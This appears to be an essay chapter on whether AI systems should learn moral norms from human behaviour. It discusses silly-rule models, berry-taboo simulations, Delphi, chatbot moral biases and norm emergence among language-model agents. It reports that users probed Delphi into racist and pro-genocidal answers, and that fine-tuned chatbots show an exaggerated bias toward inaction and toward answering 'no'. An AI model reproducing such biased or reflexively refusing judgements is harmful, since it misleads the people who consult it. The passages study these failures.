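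| Parents should put their own children first | Selection for genes that parents share with children | Yes, if it harmed those children; no, if it harmed other people's |
| Pushing a man to his death is worse than killing him with a switch | An old reaction to violence at close quarters | Only for the kinds of violence our ancestors met |
| Wives should obey their husbands | Men's control of law and opinion | No, because the harm fell on wives |
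| Five deaths are worse than one | Reasoning, or loyalty to a group that needed its members | Disputed |

Culture differs from genes in how quickly it can change and in who can influence it. People can drop a harmful custom within a generation, as Chinese families did with foot-binding, while a feeling that evolved over hundreds of thousands of years will not disappear just because it has become harmful. But powerful people can shape what others learn to find natural, and no one could influence natural selection in this way. Cameron (2014) argued that moral intuitions are fallible evidence despite Street's and Singer's objections. He then raised an objection he thought more powerful, that social forces make it hard for us to tell which of our intuitions are mistaken.

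People can also have good reasons to keep a cultural rule after its supposed origin has been discredited. For example, many people who no longer believe that God commanded a weekly day of rest still want one because they have tried working without it.

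## What machines learn from human norms

Unlike people, a machine that learns the custom of a weekly day of rest cannot find out what it misses by giving the custom up, so what it learns depends on what its designers have it copy. It can copy what people say is right, what people do, or the results people are trying to achieve. The earlier example of traders who exaggerate shows how much these can differ.

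| What the machine copies | How it could do so | What it would learn from the traders |
|---|---|---|
| What people say is right | Predict people's moral judgements | Describe goods candidly |
| What people do | Imitate recorded behaviour | Exaggerate |
| The results people aim at | Infer goals from behaviour | Get the best price |

Suppose a machine watched Tukanoan women prepare manioc, worked out that they wanted to remove the bitterness, and dropped every step that didn't seem to help. It would skip the two-day wait and slowly poison the family. A machine that copied every step would keep the family healthy, but among the Fore it would have helped cook the dead, and eating the dead spread kuru, a fatal brain disease.

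### Rules with no direct benefit

The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers, over a grill. On nine trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows, used 9, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. The other villagers mock one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers.

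Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, pointed out that a machine would break the Awá's rules if it learned only what makes an arrow fly. They called a rule "silly" if obeying it gives nobody else a direct benefit, however much it means to the people who follow it. They built a model to explain why groups might be better off with such rules.

In the model, 100 members of a group meet in pairs. At each meeting, an outsider can break a rule at one member's expense, and he obeys only if the other member is someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the first member gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, she neither gains nor loses. Members may leave for good at any time, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the others punish. Nobody knows that share, but punishers give up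 a small amount of their payoff at every meeting to show that they punish.

Silly rules let members learn, at little risk, what share of the group punishes violations. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, a member sees ten people's attitudes to punishment for every one time she has something to lose. This matters most when people have lost confidence in the group. Suppose a member thinks that 60% of the others punish. If she bases that estimate on the equivalent of 50 meetings, meeting one more non-punisher lowers it to 59%. If she bases it on the equivalent of two, the same meeting lowers it to 40%, and she may leave a group that would have benefited her.

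In simulations of such a loss of confidence, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

These benefits depend on a low signalling cost. They appeared at a cost of 0.0005 per meeting. At 0.02, a punisher in a group with 90% silly rules would lose at least as much from signalling as she could expect to gain from the important rules, and such groups collapsed quickly. The model also leaves out the burden of obeying, because the people who have to obey are outsiders whose welfare it doesn't count. It would therefore treat a requirement to wear a painful collar or undergo foot-binding as a silly rule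 that imposes little burden.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit. In their simulation, agents controlled by neural networks learned by trial and error to gather berries. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point per berry. As with bitter manioc, the delay made it very hard to learn what caused the harm.

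In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, who earned 15 points for punishing it, while the offender lost 35. Other populations had this taboo and an identical one on a harmless berry. Agents with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with one taboo did, and those with two learned faster and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues explained that punishing works the same way whatever the rule, so the taboo on the harmless berry gave agents more practice at it.

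In the 2021 manuscript of the study, Köster and colleagues reported that the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training. Each punishment reduced that total by 20 points, as much as poisoning did over about seven berries, and agents also avoided a good food.

Both studies complicate the usefulness claim, since a rule that does nothing by itself may help people follow rules that matter. Neither shows that actual dress codes or food taboos have this effect. Köster and his colleagues chose which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for enforcing the choice, so the agents would presumably have learned to avoid the most nourishing berry just as readily.

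Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a machine should not treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important. A driverless car carrying a dying passenger should break a rule of etiquette more readily than a rule about pedestrians. But if thousands of machines ignored the silly rules altogether, people might find it harder to tell whether their neighbours still enforced the important ones.

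### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that copies what people say is right. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. On situations it had not seen, it matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. It also handled small changes of context well, answering that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong.

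The public sent the online version of Delphi over four million questions, and many people tried to get bad answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but disapproved of spending $15 billion. It also gave visitors racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

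Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, measured some of these failures. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate was 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, mostly because of answers about poor and homeless people. When the statements were reworded to say that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both how the world treats poor people and how people think the world should treat them.

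Delphi learned mainly from the judgements of educated white Americans, and its answers reflected this. It called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

Critics argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that even a perfect version of Delphi could only reproduce the opinions of the people who supplied its data. Delphi's developers did not claim otherwise. They wrote that they did not necessarily endorse the judgements they released, and that Delphi was not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

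The 92.8% therefore measures agreement with American opinion. If someone had trained Delphi on the judgements of educated Englishmen in 1850, it might have scored just as well by condemning wives who disobeyed their husbands. To find the errors about poor people, the researchers had to assume that everyone has every right in the Declaration, because they could not infer this from the data. They then paid people to correct Delphi's answers to questions about race, sex and other identities, and retrained it, which cut the rate of rejected rights to 0.7%. Another version, with ten added moral rules such as "do not kill", did 3.7% better on questions designed to trip Delphi up and 2% worse on ordinary ones.

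### Chatbots and their biases

People now mostly take moral questions to general-purpose chatbots. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested several of the models behind these chatbots on moral dilemmas. Its first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans.

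When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. In other dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues found that the models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias may answer "no" both when asked whether to report a friend's fraud and when asked whether to keep quiet about it.

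Whether the preference for inaction is a mistake depends on one's moral theory. Commonsense morality holds that harming is worse than failing to help, and the models may apply that rule more strictly than most people do. No moral theory, however, justifies answering no to both questions about the fraud.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably came from fine-tuning. If so, companies introduced the biases, or enlarged ones the models had absorbed from human writing, while trying to make the models behave well. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier advised against relying on such models uncritically.

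Other work gives reason for caution about all such findings. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling a dilemma's options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that earlier claims about these models' moral judgements did not hold up.

Greater ability does not seem to bring models closer to ordinary opinion, though developers have replaced the models in these studies and better models may not have the same biases. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire about moral concerns that a nationally representative sample of people had also answered. The models differed from people and from one another, and the differences were larger among more capable models. This weakens any argument that a chatbot's rules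 must be sound because people have lived by them for centuries, since people have not lived by any rules the chatbot has altered.

### Conventions among machines

Machines may also develop norms of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; journal version 2025), researchers had language-model agents play a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues ran with people. The groups settled on shared names without central direction.

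The agents favoured some letters over others. When they could choose between Q and M, all 40 groups settled on M. Between X and Y, all 40 chose X. Between F and J, 24 chose F, a split that could easily be due to chance. When agents could use any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A from the start.

This matters for Hayek's argument because competition between groups can select among rules only if the groups have different rules. Human societies have arrived by accident at very different customs, and reformers can compare the results. Forty groups built from one model may all make the same choice, good or bad, leaving reformers nothing to compare.

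In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), simulated agents inferred rules by watching what others did and avoided doing. They passed the rules on to newcomers and converged on shared rules even when they began with none. If a few agents happened to keep away from a patch of fruit, others could take this for a rule and keep away too. Punishment can keep almost any rule in place, but these agents did not need it because they were designed to follow whatever rules they inferred.

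The experiments in *Reading the Room* (2026) test the same skill in language models. The models have to work out 48 invented rules, such as always writing more than 400 words, from a community's debates. They could not have learned these rules in their original training, so any success shows that they can pick up norms from the people around them. A model that does this well will fit in equally well whether a community's rules are good or bad.

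### Whether observed norms can supply values

Tae Wan Kim, Thomas Donaldson and John Hooker (not the rule-consequentialist Hooker) objected to teaching machines values by observation alone. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) they borrowed Moore's phrase "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of deriving what ought to be from what is. Observing that few people tell the truth, for example, doesn't show whether machines should. They considered adding the premise "machines ought to have our values", which would fill the gap in the logic. But the premise needs a defence, and it looks much worse if "we" are planters in a slave society.

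*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a norm is not valid just because it evolved. It recommends combining observation of people with principles they reach by reasoning. For example, a machine might learn by observation that customers take "last one in stock" literally. A principle against deception would then forbid the machine to use the phrase when there are plenty more in the warehouse.

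Observation cannot show what matters, but once someone has decided that well-being matters, observation can show which rules promote it. A machine could then treat an old and widespread norm as fallible evidence about what does good, as Mill did.

A machine also has good reasons to stay close to shared norms even if it could reason for itself. People can predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong, and an argument for something nearly everyone condemns is probably mistaken. Anthropic adopted this view in its 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It wants Claude to act conventionally by default, to respect basic norms that most people share, and to take a serious conflict with them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that the constitution generally favours good judgement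 over fixed rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation.

Moore gave similar advice, but only about rules that are both useful and popular. Anthropic's default is safest for norms such as those against murder and lying, which have justifications beyond their popularity.

Another reason for caution is that many people may consult the same model. Suppose 1,000 people face the same hard choice and each independently has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. About 300 will go wrong, and the others can learn from their mistakes. If all 1,000 follow a single model that has a 70% chance of being right, there is a 30% chance that everyone goes wrong, leaving nobody to show that another choice was better. But once the model's developers discover the mistake, they can correct it for everyone at once.

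### When circumstances change

Machines learn norms from records that are always partly out of date, whereas Mill's sailor got a new almanac every year. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of children's stories, which researchers have used to teach norms to machines. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about raising children that parents have since dropped, and robots that act on them could help keep those ideas alive. A machine trained in 1892 on the previous forty years of British newspapers would have taken three-quarters of its text from a time before wives could keep their property.

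A rule can also lose its usefulness because a machine is following it. Sidgwick saw that gratitude is useful because people need help they cannot buy, but a purchasing program needs no such help. If it copied the rule and favoured suppliers who had sent it gifts, its owner would bear the cost.

A moral rule that is best for people may not be best for machines. A machine could learn a rule about lying with hundreds of exceptions, which few parents could teach a child. Such a rule might do more good, but people would find it harder to know when to believe the machine.

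The guidance claim may not hold for an unusually good judge, but a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question is not that kind of judge. Until its developers fix this inconsistency, the model will probably do more good by following the rule.

Copying rules does not by itself improve them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a way for machines to update them. Contractualists hold that the right rules are those that the people affected would agree to. Under this proposal, a machine would treat a rule as the stored result of such an agreement, so that it need not work out the agreement each time, and would reconsider what people would agree to when circumstances change. For example, a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may no longer matter once the emergency is over, and a machine that knew why someone had put it up could drive on.

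This should work well for traffic signs, whose purpose everyone knows, and badly for the two days' wait for manioc, whose purpose people may not know. The result also depends on how the machine models the agreement. If it had predicted what a husband and wife would accept in 1850 under their existing circumstances, the wife might have agreed to obey because she had no earnings of her own and nowhere to go.
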